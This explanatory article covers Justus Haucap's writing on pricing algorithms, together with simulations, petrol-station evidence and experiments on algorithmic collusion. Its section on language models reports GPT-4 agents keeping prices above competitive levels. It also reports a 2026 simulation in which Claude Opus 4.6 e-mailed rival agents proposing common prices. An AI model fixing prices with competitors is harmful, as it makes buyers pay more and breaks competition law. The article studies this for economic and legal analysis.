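# Justus Haucap on algorithmic pricing and the risk of algorithmic collusion

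## Who Haucap is and what he has written on pricing algorithms

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends a firm's prices, often in response to rivals' prices. It is common in online retail and has spread to other trades, including filling stations. The European Commission reported in 2017 that a majority of online retailers tracked their competitors' prices, and that two-thirds of those used software to do it. Automatic pricing can help a firm follow changes in cost and demand more closely, but some economists fear that it can also keep prices high if rival firms' programs settle into a pattern of not undercutting each other. Cartel law is hard to apply to that outcome because it prohibits certain agreements and contacts between firms, and the programs may reach the pattern without either.

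Justus Haucap, born in 1969, is a German economist who has written on the risk of algorithmic collusion as part of a wider interest in competition in digital markets. Since August 2009 he has directed the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) at Heinrich Heine University. His short DICE biography, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Justus Haucap*, lists his research fields as competition policy, regulation, the digital economy and the economics of institutions.

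### Posts and background

Outside academia, Haucap is best known for his time on the Monopolies Commission, the expert body that advises the German federal government on competition policy. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a member from July 2006 to June 2014 and chairman from July 2008 to July 2012. He lists himself as a co-author of the commission's reports from those years, which deal mostly with post, rail, telecommunications and energy. He did not write anything the commission has published on pricing software since he left.

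He has also been a partner since 2013 in Düsseldorf Competition Economics, a consultancy formerly called DICE Consult. In August 2025 he joined the group of academic advisers that the economics minister, Katherina Reiche, set up for evidence-based economic policy. These posts let him advise on policy and give him a commercial interest in competition questions generally. None of the companies and associations whose boards he lists makes pricing software.

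Haucap came to the subject through work on cartels and petrol prices. He published a study in 2010 of legal and illegal cartels in Germany between 1958 and 2004, and an article in 2017 on fuel prices at German filling stations, both with the economist Ulrich Heimeshoff and a different third author each time. He was second examiner of a 2023 dissertation in Florence by Philip Hanspach, who later published a study of automated pricing in online retail with Geza Sapi and Marcel Wieting. Other people do much of the research on pricing algorithms at DICE, the Düsseldorf institute Haucap runs. *Pricing algorithms in hybrid competition between human actors and algorithms* describes a DICE project led by Hans-Theo Normann, with Martin Sternberg and Tobias Werner as researchers. According to the project description, it is a major problem that algorithms can prevent competition without explicit collusion.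 This is the position of Normann's project, and Haucap's role as head of the institute does not show that he shares it.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion means that rival firms, such as two filling stations on opposite sides of a road, keep their prices above the competitive level because if one cut its price, the others would punish it.

Suppose the owners of two petrol stations each pay €1.60 for a litre of petrol. Drivers buy 10,000 litres a day from the cheaper station, or half from each if the prices are equal. While the price is well above cost, either owner can win all the customers by charging a cent less, so competition pushes the price down to about €1.61. Each station then makes €50 a day. If both charged €1.70, each would make €500 a day.

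The owners could telephone each other and agree on €1.70. This is explicit collusion, which relies on an agreement or other contact between the firms.

They could also arrive at €1.70 without communicating. One owner raises the price in the morning, the other sees the sign across the road and follows, and both understand what would happen if either undercut the other. An owner who cuts to €1.69 sells all 10,000 litres and makes €900 that day, €400 more than before. But if the rival drops to €1.61 the next morning and the first owner has to follow, each is back to €50, and the owner who started it loses €450 for every day the price war lasts. One day wipes out the gain, so neither cuts. This is tacit collusion, which firms reach without agreement or contact, by observing and responding to each other's prices.

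The example also shows why software might matter. The €400 gain depends on the rival taking a whole day to respond. If the rival responds within an hour, and sales are spread evenly over the day, the gain shrinks to about €17. If the rival uses a program that checks prices every few minutes, undercutting gains almost nothing. Speed alone does not explain how two stations reach €1.70. Getting there without communicating is the harder part, and it is the subject of the simulation studies.

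Whether the owners telephoned each other makes no difference to the driver, but it is decisive in law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the German competition act forbid agreements that restrict competition. They also forbid concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with coordination that falls short of an agreement. An owner who sends a rival tomorrow's price list may therefore violate these rules even if neither side promises anything, while an owner who only looks at the rival's prices across the road does not.

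There are good reasons to draw the line there. A court can order two people to stop telephoning, but it is hard to see what it would order an owner to do about a rival's price sign in plain view. Ignoring the sign would be bad business and would stop the owner from matching a rival's price cut, which is how competition is supposed to work. Equal prices are also to be expected at €1.61 as well as at €1.70, so a ban on parallel pricing would catch competitors along with colluders unless the authority knew the competitive price, and then it would be close to setting prices itself.

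This rule leaves some harmful conduct legal. That seemed tolerable when people thought tacit collusion was rare because it required few firms, similar products and a good view of each other's prices. Pricing algorithms have reopened the debate over whether it is tolerable.

German lawyers apply the existing prohibition to software too. Wiese and Urban (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Preissetzer* ("artificial intelligence as price-setter"), hold that the same standards apply to cases involving AI as to "analogue" agreements, and they cite the European Commission's guidelines in support. Their first group of cases is the easiest, because people collude and merely use AI as a tool. In the next group, firms share a pool of data or an AI system, and the shared supplier may become the centre of a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which rivals coordinate through a third party. The law is harder to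 apply to algorithmic collusion in the narrow sense, where each firm runs its own program, nobody has instructed any of the programs to collude, and prices still rise. Under the definitions above, this is tacit collusion, which the prohibition does not cover unless someone can show some kind of contact.

### From price discrimination to collusion: the texts in order

Haucap's publication list has several hundred items and extends into 2026, but only one title, that of his 2021 chapter, contains the word "algorithm". His other related publications concern data, platforms, petrol prices or the fairness of prices, and are useful mainly for showing how he came to write the chapter.

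In 2017 Haucap was concerned with a different pricing question, whether sellers who know a lot about their customers will charge them different prices. *Ordnungspolitik in der digitalen Welt* ("regulatory policy in the digital world"), which he wrote with Heimeshoff, has a subsection on big data and price differentiation. Its other headings cover monopoly on platform markets, the sharing economy, and the Google Shopping case, and none mentions collusion. The references recorded for the paper in IDEAS, a database of economics papers, include three works on personalised or history-based prices and none on collusion by software. The paper came out as a Düsseldorf working paper in 2017 and in an edited volume the next year, for readers in economics and economic policy.

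In the same year, Haucap, Heimeshoff and colleagues (2017) published *Auswirkungen der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe (MTS-K)*, a study of filling stations that Haucap cited again in 2021. It examined changes in the behaviour of sellers and buyers under Germany's fuel price transparency unit, to which stations must report their price changes. The unit exists to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets rival stations see each other's prices immediately, which is why the German petrol market later became a natural place to look for algorithmic collusion.

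For business readers, he wrote about which pricing practices customers will accept. In a September 2017 interview with the grocery trade newspaper *Lebensmittelzeitung*, headlined "Gefährliches Spiel" ("dangerous game"), he discussed dynamic pricing and how it might backfire on retailers. With the marketing scholars Werner Reinartz and Nico Wiegand, he published an article in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2018 on when customers accept personalised prices, and two related pieces in German management magazines. These all concern prices that vary between customers or from hour to hour, which a firm can set without any understanding with its rivals.

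On 27 April 2018 the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche* printed his column "Die heimlichen Kartelle im Netz" ("the secret cartels on the net"). The headline is about cartels and no longer about price discrimination, though it does not mention algorithms. Two broader surveys followed. The first, written in 2019 for the policy journal *Intereconomics*, covers competition in a data-driven economy. The second, written in 2020 for a German journal aimed at economics students, covers what digitalisation means for competition and cartel law.

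The chapter began as a talk for a conference on regulating algorithms that the Bonn law professor Daniel Zimmer convened in September 2020. According to Universität Bonn's programme *Tagung „Regulierung für Algorithmen“* (2020), Haucap was to speak on the first afternoon, straight after a philosopher's opening lecture, on the possible welfare effects of using algorithms. The organisers gave the cartel prohibition to Andreas Heinemann of Zurich and the abuse of dominant positions to Petra Pohlmann of Münster, both on the second day. Haucap was not on the five-member panel on algorithms and cartel law. His part was to present the economics to an audience made up largely of lawyers, not to set out a full legal programme.

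Haucap published the written version of his talk, *Mögliche Wohlfahrtswirkungen eines Einsatzes von Algorithmen* ("possible welfare effects of using algorithms"), in March 2021 as number 109 in the Düsseldorf institute's policy series. The working paper is about 31 pages long, and the text also appeared that year as pages 43 to 68 of Zimmer's volume *Regulierung für Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz*. The working paper cites an October 2020 article on big data and price discrimination, so he was still adding to the text after the conference, which took place a month before that article.

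Since then he has reached a wider public through two podcasts, one on competition with the law professor Rupprecht Podszun ("Bei Anruf Wettbewerb") and one on economic policy with the economist Lars Feld, and through a regular column for the *Rheinische Post*, a Düsseldorf daily. His list includes these only as series, without the individual episodes and columns. Among the articles, books and newspaper pieces he lists individually, no title after 2021 refers to algorithms or pricing software. His written case on the subject therefore rests largely on one chapter, finished before most of the evidence from real markets was available.

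### What the 2021 chapter covers

Collusion is one of several topics in the chapter. According to Blackwell's synopsis of Zimmer's volume, all the contributors were asked where algorithms need regulation and where their development and use can be left to the market. An economist answers that by looking at welfare, meaning the gains that buyers and sellers together draw from trade, and at how those gains are divided. The library record for Haucap's paper lists welfare analysis, antitrust law and loyalty programmes as subjects. With loyalty card data, a retailer can see who bought what and send a discount to one household but not another.

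IDEAS lists fifteen references for *Mögliche Wohlfahrtswirkungen eines Einsatzes von Algorithmen*. Four concern privacy and the value of personal data. One of these is an experiment by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Normann on "unraveling", in which people with favourable data disclose it, making silence look suspicious and putting pressure on others to disclose too. Three concern price discrimination and whether buyers think it fair. One paper examines what naive borrowers lose in the American credit-card market, and another examines competition between search engines. Four are about collusion by algorithm: a legal and economic survey by Ulrich Schwalbe, another by Lea Bernhardt and Ralf Dewenter, the simulations of Emilio Calvano and colleagues, and a first study of German petrol prices by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. All four date from 2018 or later, which partly explains why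 the 2017 references include nothing like them. The citations show that Haucap was aware of these works, but not whether he agreed with them.

Personalised pricing and collusion have very different effects on welfare, though they are easy to confuse because both can mean that software makes people pay more. For example, a seller might have a product that costs €4 to supply and two possible customers, one willing to pay €10 and the other €6. The best single price is €10, which brings a profit of €6 and turns the second customer away. With personalised prices of €10 and €6, the seller serves both customers and makes €8, so there is one more sale and nobody is worse off. If the second customer is instead willing to pay €8, the best single price is €8, both customers buy, and the first keeps a benefit of €2. Personalised prices take that €2 away without creating a new sale. Whether price discrimination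 does harm therefore depends on the case, and it may even lower prices where several sellers compete for the same customer.

Collusion has no such favourable case in this simple setting. When the two filling stations raise their price from €1.61 to €1.70, drivers pay €900 more a day for the same petrol. If some of them drive less as a result, nobody benefits from the lost sales. An economist can therefore be relaxed about personalised prices and still worry about collusion, and the same pricing program may be capable of both. How much to worry depends on whether programs learn to keep prices up without being instructed to, and the simulations Haucap cited had just produced their first results on this question.

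## Theory and computer simulations, and how Haucap reads them

Economists treat the two filling stations from the previous section as players in a repeated game, in which the same firms set prices repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. Each firm weighs profit today against profit later. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one euro earned a period from now, so a firm with a δ close to 1 is patient.

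Three profits decide whether a high price can last. Call πC what each firm earns per period while both keep the price up, πD what a firm earns in the period when it undercuts, and πN what each earns when they compete. Suppose that any undercutting leads to competitive prices for ever after. Keeping the price up is then worth πC/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second if

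δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

When two sellers with the same costs offer an identical product, competition pushes their profits to zero. If they collude, each gets half the monopoly profit, but a seller who charges slightly less gets almost all of it. As shares of the monopoly profit, the threshold is therefore (1 − ½)/(1 − 0), or one half. For the filling stations, which set prices in whole cents, it is (900 − 500)/(900 − 50), or about 0.47. With more sellers, each share is smaller and undercutting is more tempting, so the threshold rises to two-thirds for three sellers and 0.9 for ten.

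A "period" here is the time a rival needs to respond. At an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.95 if the response takes a year and above 0.999 if it takes a day. Faster software raises δ without changing the threshold, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

However, sellers who see each other's prices every day easily meet the threshold even without software, and many of them still compete. One reason is that sustaining a high price requires sellers to notice price cuts, which is harder when discounts are secret or personalised. Another is that reaching a high price is difficult, because competing in every period is just as stable.

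### How Q-learning works

The simulations examine whether programs can reach a high price by trial and error. Most of them use Q-learning, a simple method in which the program keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation (s) and a price it could charge (a). The number, Q(s, a), is its current estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program corrects the number it has just used:

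new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the profit just earned, and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. If the old estimate is 5.0, the profit is 0.30, the best estimate in the next situation is 6.0 and δ is 0.95, the bracket equals 0.30 + 5.70 − 5.0 = 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate rises to 5.15.

The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, since otherwise it would never retest prices that got low estimates early on. These random choices are frequent at first and gradually die out. The program is given no information about demand or the existence of a rival.

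### What Calvano and colleagues found

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the simulation study that Haucap's chapter cites, has two such programs compete. The two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 to make, and buyers can also buy nothing. The cheaper product attracts more buyers but doesn't take the whole market. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92.

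The programs chose from 15 equally spaced prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program's memory held only the two prices from the previous period. This gave 225 possible situations with 15 possible prices in each, so each program had 3,375 values to learn. The researchers set δ at 0.95 and tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, with 1,000 runs for each. A run ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

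They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. Across the combinations it averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, and in the case the researchers examined most closely it was 0.85. With their demand figures, each seller earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, so a gain of 0.85 means a profit of about 0.320, because (0.320 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) = 0.85. Prices were further from the monopoly level than profits were. If both sellers charged one steady price, a profit of 0.320 would correspond to a price of about 1.77, which is 20% above the competitive price but only around two-thirds of the way to the monopoly price. Profit changes little near its peak, so the last part of the price increase adds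 hardly any profit.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning was over. The other program cut its own price in the next period, though nobody had written this response into the software, and over the following periods both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels. The program that cut its price first generally lost more in this short price war than it had gained.

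A short price war is enough to deter undercutting in this market. A seller who undercuts the monopoly price in the most profitable way gains about 0.074 once, but loses about 0.115 in a single period at competitive prices. Collusion at the monopoly price can last only if δ is at least about 0.39. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell below 0.2, roughly as expected if the high prices depended on the threat of losing future profit.

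Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The effect also persisted when the sellers differed in cost and demand.

The weak point was the learning time, which averaged 850,000 periods in the main case. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, calculated that this would take more than three years at 30 price updates an hour, the fastest rate Amazon's interface accepted. A firm would have to put up with random prices for much of that time, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

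### The two surveys, and what Haucap had to go on

The two surveys that Haucap cites next to this study are more sceptical about algorithmic collusion. In *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, Ulrich Schwalbe (2018) objected to legal scholars who thought it was easy or even inevitable. He cited computer science research that found cooperation between algorithms to be neither quick nor certain, and laboratory experiments in which groups of more than two firms, played by people, rarely colluded unless they could communicate. Programs could learn to communicate, but only in limited ways. He concluded that algorithmic collusion was not a particularly relevant concern at the time. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), an article for competition lawyers, cites him together with Thibault Schrepel, who had written of the "fundamental unimportance" of the subject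 for antitrust law.

Bernhardt and Dewenter (2020), in *Collusion by code or algorithmic collusion?*, distinguish algorithmic collusion from "collusion by code", in which people decide to fix prices and use software to carry out the arrangement. This is conventional price-fixing, except that the software lets firms adjust prices in seconds instead of after hours or days of negotiation. Bernhardt and Dewenter questioned whether algorithmic collusion was yet a real threat, partly because they assumed that most pricing software still followed simple rules.

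One of their examples is a biology textbook that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised the prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and the sellers probably had not colluded. The case is a warning against treating every strange or high price as evidence of coordination.

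One of the conditions Bernhardt and Dewenter list for algorithmic collusion looks too strict. They hold that the programs need some way to exchange information about their future prices and strategies, but the programs in the simulation had none. Each saw only last period's prices, and that was enough to support a price war and a return to high prices. The same result counts against part of Schwalbe's argument, because collusion without communication appeared with three and four sellers as well as two. It doesn't refute his point that such collusion is difficult, given the time the programs needed.

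Three years before the chapter, Haucap (2018) discussed prices set by algorithms in *Big Data aus wettbewerbs- und ordnungspolitischer Perspektive* ("big data from the perspective of competition and regulatory policy"). He treated them, alongside dynamic and personalised pricing, as one of several consequences of firms having more data. In *Mögliche Wohlfahrtswirkungen eines Einsatzes von Algorithmen*, he cites works on collusion from both sides of the debate, but the citations do not show which limits of the simulations mattered most to him.

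The two surveys and the simulations suggest that programs can learn to collude in a simple market. When Haucap wrote his chapter, it was unknown whether they would do so quickly enough to matter in a real one. Most of the work on that question came later.

### Speed, numbers and unfamiliar rivals

Florian Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reviewed the debate from a computer science perspective and thought that economists and lawyers overestimated what machine learning could do. In simple simulated markets, researchers can use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems that practitioners face elsewhere. Dorner expected these problems to be especially damaging to learned collusion because it is so delicate. He was more worried about several firms using one central pricing program.

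Hettich tested part of this objection. He kept the same simulated market but replaced the Q-learning table with a deep neural network, which estimates the value of every price from the prices last charged. The network applies what it learns about one pair of prices to similar pairs, whereas Q-learning with a table has to learn each entry separately. The table also grows much faster as sellers are added. Going from two sellers to three increases the table from 3,375 entries to 50,625, but the network only from 1,647 adjustable numbers to 1,679.

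Pairs of these programs consistently learned to collude, and their prices began to rise after about 20,000 periods. At 30 price changes an hour, that takes about four weeks instead of three years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because prices were only starting to rise at four weeks, but the improvement is still very large. A firm could also do much of the training on a simulated market before using the program on real customers. The claim that learning takes too long was therefore a fair criticism of Q-learning, but not of learning software in general.

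Schwalbe's doubts about larger markets held up better. In Hettich's simulations of up to ten sellers, collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew and disappeared by seven at the latest. It seemed to become possible again in larger groups when he changed the information the programs received to reflect how they learn. That requires a particular design choice, which several competing designers would presumably have to make.

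The programs in most of these studies also learned together, against a rival of the same type. Real firms buy software from different suppliers and start using it at different times. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn paired programs that had learned to collude with one rival with new rivals. Collusion consistently broke down and prices returned to the competitive level. The programs had adapted to one rival's behaviour and had not learned a general way of cooperating. When the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could use, collusion survived the change of rival, because there was less to adapt to.

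Cesare Carissimo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, arguing that the programs collude only if their designers choose matching settings, and that this choice amounts to explicit collusion between the designers. This seems too strong as a general rule, because two firms could end up with matching settings by buying the same product or keeping the defaults, with no understanding between them. But simulations with learning algorithms have done less to address the objection about unfamiliar rivals than any other, and that objection matters a good deal for the risk in practice.

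### High prices without collusion

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing*, compared two kinds of pricing program. The first learns only from the price it actually charged. The second also works out what it would have earned at every other price, given what the rival did. When the programs gave no weight to future profit, the first kind could end up close to the monopoly price, while the second arrived at competitive prices.

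These high prices come from poor learning rather than collusion in the usual sense, because a program that ignores the future cannot be deterred by the prospect of a price war. Suppose a program tries a low price early on, when its rival's price is also low, and earns little. It lowers its estimate for that price and stops charging it. Later the rival raises its price and undercutting would be profitable, but the program no longer tries the low price often enough to learn this. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov (2024) reached a related result in *Collusion by mistake*. Q-learning programs that experimented more thoroughly priced more competitively, and some more sophisticated programs exploited the ones that appeared to be colluding.

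Buyers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the cause affects how prices are likely to change as software improves. If high prices come from poor learning, better software should reduce them, because a firm gains by replacing a program that misses chances to undercut rivals. If they come from learned punishment, better software may make them more stable. The forced price cut in the 2020 study is good evidence of punishment in that setting, but not in every simulation where prices end up above the competitive level. A study that reports only prices or profits cannot distinguish between the two causes.

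### Markets run by language models

Newer simulations use large language models, whose training data includes a great deal of text about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) let two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices in a market like the earlier one. In each of 300 rounds, each copy received the recent prices, its own results and its notes from earlier rounds, then chose a new price. The instructions did not mention collusion.

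Both sellers soon charged more than the competitive price. How much more depended on wording in the instructions that could seem harmless. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they reminded the model that a lower price sells more units. The researchers also found that concerns about starting a price war, expressed in the models' written plans, contributed to the high prices.

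Three hundred rounds would take ten hours at 30 price changes an hour. This answers what remained of the objection about time, and the experiment used a model that is now several generations old. It also partly weakens the objection about unfamiliar rivals, because a language model needs no training against a particular opponent, although both sellers in this experiment used the same model. *How Pricing Algorithms Are Changing the Competitive Landscape*, a podcast from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW with the economist Adrian Hillenbrand, describes an experiment in which autonomous language models coordinated about as much as people did. That finding is more modest, since how much people coordinate depends on the market.

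Language models can also write to each other, which the earlier programs could not. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in 2026 on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines and could exchange e-mails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors, and they raised their prices accordingly. This is explicit collusion, even though no person suggested it. Schwalbe had argued that larger groups need to communicate to collude, and that programs were still bad at communicating. If he was right about larger groups, language models could make collusion feasible in markets with too many sellers for Q-learning, but they would leave messages that an authority could read.

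## Evidence from real markets and from experiments with people

Field data record prices that real customers paid, but they are harder to interpret than simulations. In a simulation, researchers can read a program's strategy directly, or force it to cut its price and watch what happens, but they cannot do either with the software a filling station buys. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021) describe three obstacles in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*: researchers can rarely see which firms use pricing software, the firms that adopt it are not a random sample, and even a proven rise in margins does not reveal the strategy behind it.

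### Pricing software at German filling stations

German petrol is a good market for studying how pricing software affects competition, because stations must report every price change to the transparency unit. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), the first field study of the subject, which Haucap cited in his chapter six months later. Pricing software had become widely available to German stations by mid-2017. One product, from the Danish company a2i Systems, sets prices using past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather, then adjusts itself based on the resulting sales.

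Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They found the week in which each station's pricing changed most abruptly on each of three measures: how often it changed its price, how large the average change was, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within eight weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this criterion. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, which is a good reason to think the test detected software use.

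Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because an unusually good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made by brand headquarters. A brand that adopts the software can subsidise it and train its stations, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own manager or location. The brands' decisions were also unknown, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

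On average, margins rose by 0.7 cents a litre after adoption, or about 9%. The change was not statistically significant at stations with no competitor in their postcode. Software can also raise margins by predicting demand or following wholesale costs more closely, but stations without rivals should benefit from that too. Where there were two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 2.2 cents, or about 28%, if both did. With VAT, that is about 2.6 cents at the pump, or €1.30 for a 50-litre tank.

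Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), had already summarised it for competition lawyers in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team had stopped using the size of price changes as a measure and started measuring how strongly stations reacted to crude oil prices and local weather.

| | 2020 version | Later version |
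|---|---|---|
| Test for adoption | two of three measures within eight weeks | two of four measures within four weeks |
| Stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average change in margin | +9% | about +15% |
| Stations with no local rival | no significant change | no increase |
| Small markets, only some stations adopt | no change (two stations) | no increase (two or three stations) |
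| Small markets, all stations adopt | +28% (two stations) | almost +40% (two or three stations) |

The pattern is the same in both versions, but the size of the effect is less certain. A webinar announcement from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, puts Ershov's figure at 30%, not almost 40%, for small markets where every station adopts. In the 2020 version, the researchers also used local broadband quality in place of brand decisions. The resulting estimates were in the same direction but about five times as large. The two methods may pick out different groups of stations, but the gap is too wide to treat 9% or 15% as precise.

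The researchers offer two pieces of evidence that the cause was collusion. In the 2020 version, margins started to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing programs, which suggested to them that the programs had gradually learned to collude. The later version adds that, in markets where all stations had adopted the programs, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, which takes away the reward for undercutting. It did not become more likely to follow a price increase.

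Both findings have other possible explanations. A seller can program "match every cut at once" as a fixed rule, without any learning. The one-year delay is also hard to reconcile with the Q-learning simulations. German stations changed their prices about 6.5 times a day in 2015, or some 2,400 times a year. That is a tiny fraction of the periods that the programs in the best-known simulation needed. Software that starts from historical data could learn much faster, but people might also have changed the settings during the year.

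People outside the industry also don't know which software product each station used. If two neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier, the coordination may have come from the supplier, which would make it closer to a hub-and-spoke cartel than to programs learning separately. Clark and Ershov therefore want the authorities to take a census of petrol pricing software, and they say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm. A brand's headquarters may also have changed other things about its pricing in 2017, and the brand-based method would then wrongly attribute the effects of those changes to the software. Still, better forecasting alone would not explain why margins rose only where all the competing stations had adopted the software.

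### Haucap's own research on petrol prices

Haucap's main study of this market, a 2017 paper with four co-authors, is about the transparency unit, which he helped bring about. He and the Monopolies Commission both proposed it in 2012. When the unit came up for its first official evaluation, the oil industry's association paid for the research behind the paper, as Haucap and his co-authors state in it.

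Because the unit informs rivals as well as drivers, it could strengthen or weaken competition. Haucap and colleagues studied 327 stations in Hamburg, Cologne, Leipzig and Munich, comparing ten weeks of 2012, before the unit existed, with ten weeks of 2015. Unlike most earlier researchers, they knew how much petrol each station sold at each price.

The average number of price changes per station rose from 3.9 to 6.5 a day, mostly because stations cut prices more often. The gap between a station's highest and lowest price of the day grew from 5.4 to 12.2 cents a litre. Drivers made use of the wider gap, and the average price they paid went from 1.5 cents below the simple average of posted prices in 2012 to 3.2 cents below it in 2015. The team concluded that competition had become more intense and that earlier fears that transparency would encourage collusion seemed unfounded.

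The evidence that drivers bought more cleverly is good. The evidence on competition is weaker, because the study compares two years in which oil prices were very different, has no comparison group and does not report margins. *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices* (Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth, 2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that German prices had risen relative to theirs. Heimeshoff is an author of both papers. Haucap's team objected that national averages hide differences between places and times of day, and mostly do not account for how much petrol was sold at each price. This objection is serious because, by the team's own figures, the gap between posted and paid prices widened by about 1.8 cents, so posted prices could have risen by that much without drivers paying more.

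Helmedag (2024), in *Preissetzungsregeln für Kraftstoffe* ("pricing rules for fuels"), remains sceptical of the unit. He argues that local prices differ much less than its supporters expected and that easier price comparison seems to encourage stations to price in parallel.

Unlike Assad and colleagues, Haucap and his co-authors treat frequent price changes as a sign of competition. They draw on North American research on petrol prices that jump once and then fall in many small steps as stations undercut each other. Assad and colleagues treat frequent changes as a sign of pricing software, and found that margins rose after it arrived. Both interpretations can be right. When people set prices, many small cuts usually mean that sellers are competing for customers. Software that matches every cut within minutes also produces many small cuts, but it gives rivals little reason to cut first. The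 number of price changes is therefore a less reliable measure of competition once such software is in use. Haucap's data end in 2015, before the software became widely available, so his reassuring result on transparency may not apply to the market after 2017.

He does not connect transparency with algorithms in that study, but Clark and Ershov do. They consider algorithmic pricing especially problematic where governments publish petrol prices, because the programs can train on the data and monitor rivals perfectly. An official report to the Bundestag also assumed that fuel companies of all sizes used the information published for drivers.

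Haucap does not mention software in his most recent written comments on the petrol market either. In *Stellungnahme für die Anhörung im Ausschuss für Wirtschaft und Energie*, a statement to the Bundestag's economic affairs committee, Haucap (2026) warned that an Austrian plan to allow price increases only three times a week could backfire, because coordination tends to be easier when prices change less often. This need not contradict the theory that fast reactions help collusion, because the Austrian plan limits only increases. A station could still respond to a rival's cut immediately, while having fewer occasions to raise prices might make it easier for stations to raise them together.

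In the same statement, he said that market power in the fuel trade lies mainly with the refineries. The available figures give this view some support. He and his colleague Leonard Gregor estimate that German refinery margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, relative to those in the region around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. The average effect of pricing software in the 2020 study was 0.7 cents. However, the software's effect could outlast the wartime rise in margins.

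### People and programs in the same market

In laboratory experiments, people act as sellers in a simple market. Researchers know which sellers are programs and how those programs work, which avoids the two biggest problems of the petrol study. Experiments can also show whether programs charge more than people would, a question that simulations with programs alone leave open. This comparison is needed because people sometimes collude tacitly too, so prices above the competitive level do not prove that software makes a market worse.

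In *Hybrid Collusion*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) had groups of three or four sellers choose between a high price of 100 and a low price of 60. With three sellers, each earned 800 if all chose the high price and 480 if all chose the low one. A seller who alone chose the low price took every customer and earned 1,440, while the others earned nothing. Groups stayed together for at least 20 rounds before the researchers reshuffled them, and everyone played three such series.

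In some groups, a program set one seller's price. It started with the high price, and in each later round the probability that it set the high price equaled the share of its rivals that had done so in the previous round. For example, if one of two rivals had set the high price, the probability was 50%. Some participants knew whether a program was present, while others, in three-seller markets, knew only that there was a 50% chance of one.

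Collusion among three people who punish undercutting forever requires a discount factor δ of at least (1,440 − 800)/(1,440 − 480), or two-thirds. Replacing one of them with the program raises this to about 0.69, because the program punishes undercutting less. That should make collusion slightly harder. But the program is also committed to cooperating at the start, which reduces the risk of being the first to charge a high price. Normann and Sternberg expected this second effect to be stronger.

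They were right about markets with three sellers, which were significantly more collusive with a program than without one. In markets with four sellers, they found no significant difference. Whether people knew about the program did not seem to matter. More surprisingly, the firm with the program earned significantly less than its rivals. When one person undercut, the program sold nothing in that round and still had an even chance of charging the high price in the next. All the firms gained from the higher prices, but each would have preferred that a rival use the program, which is a reason to doubt that firms would choose this kind of software on their own.

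In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, first circulated in 2021, Werner (2025) studied programs that had found their own strategies. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated buyers bought from the cheapest seller if the price was no higher than 4. The competitive price was 1. Werner first trained Q-learning programs against each other. He then fixed their strategies and had people compete with them, varying the number of programs in markets of two and three sellers. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another.

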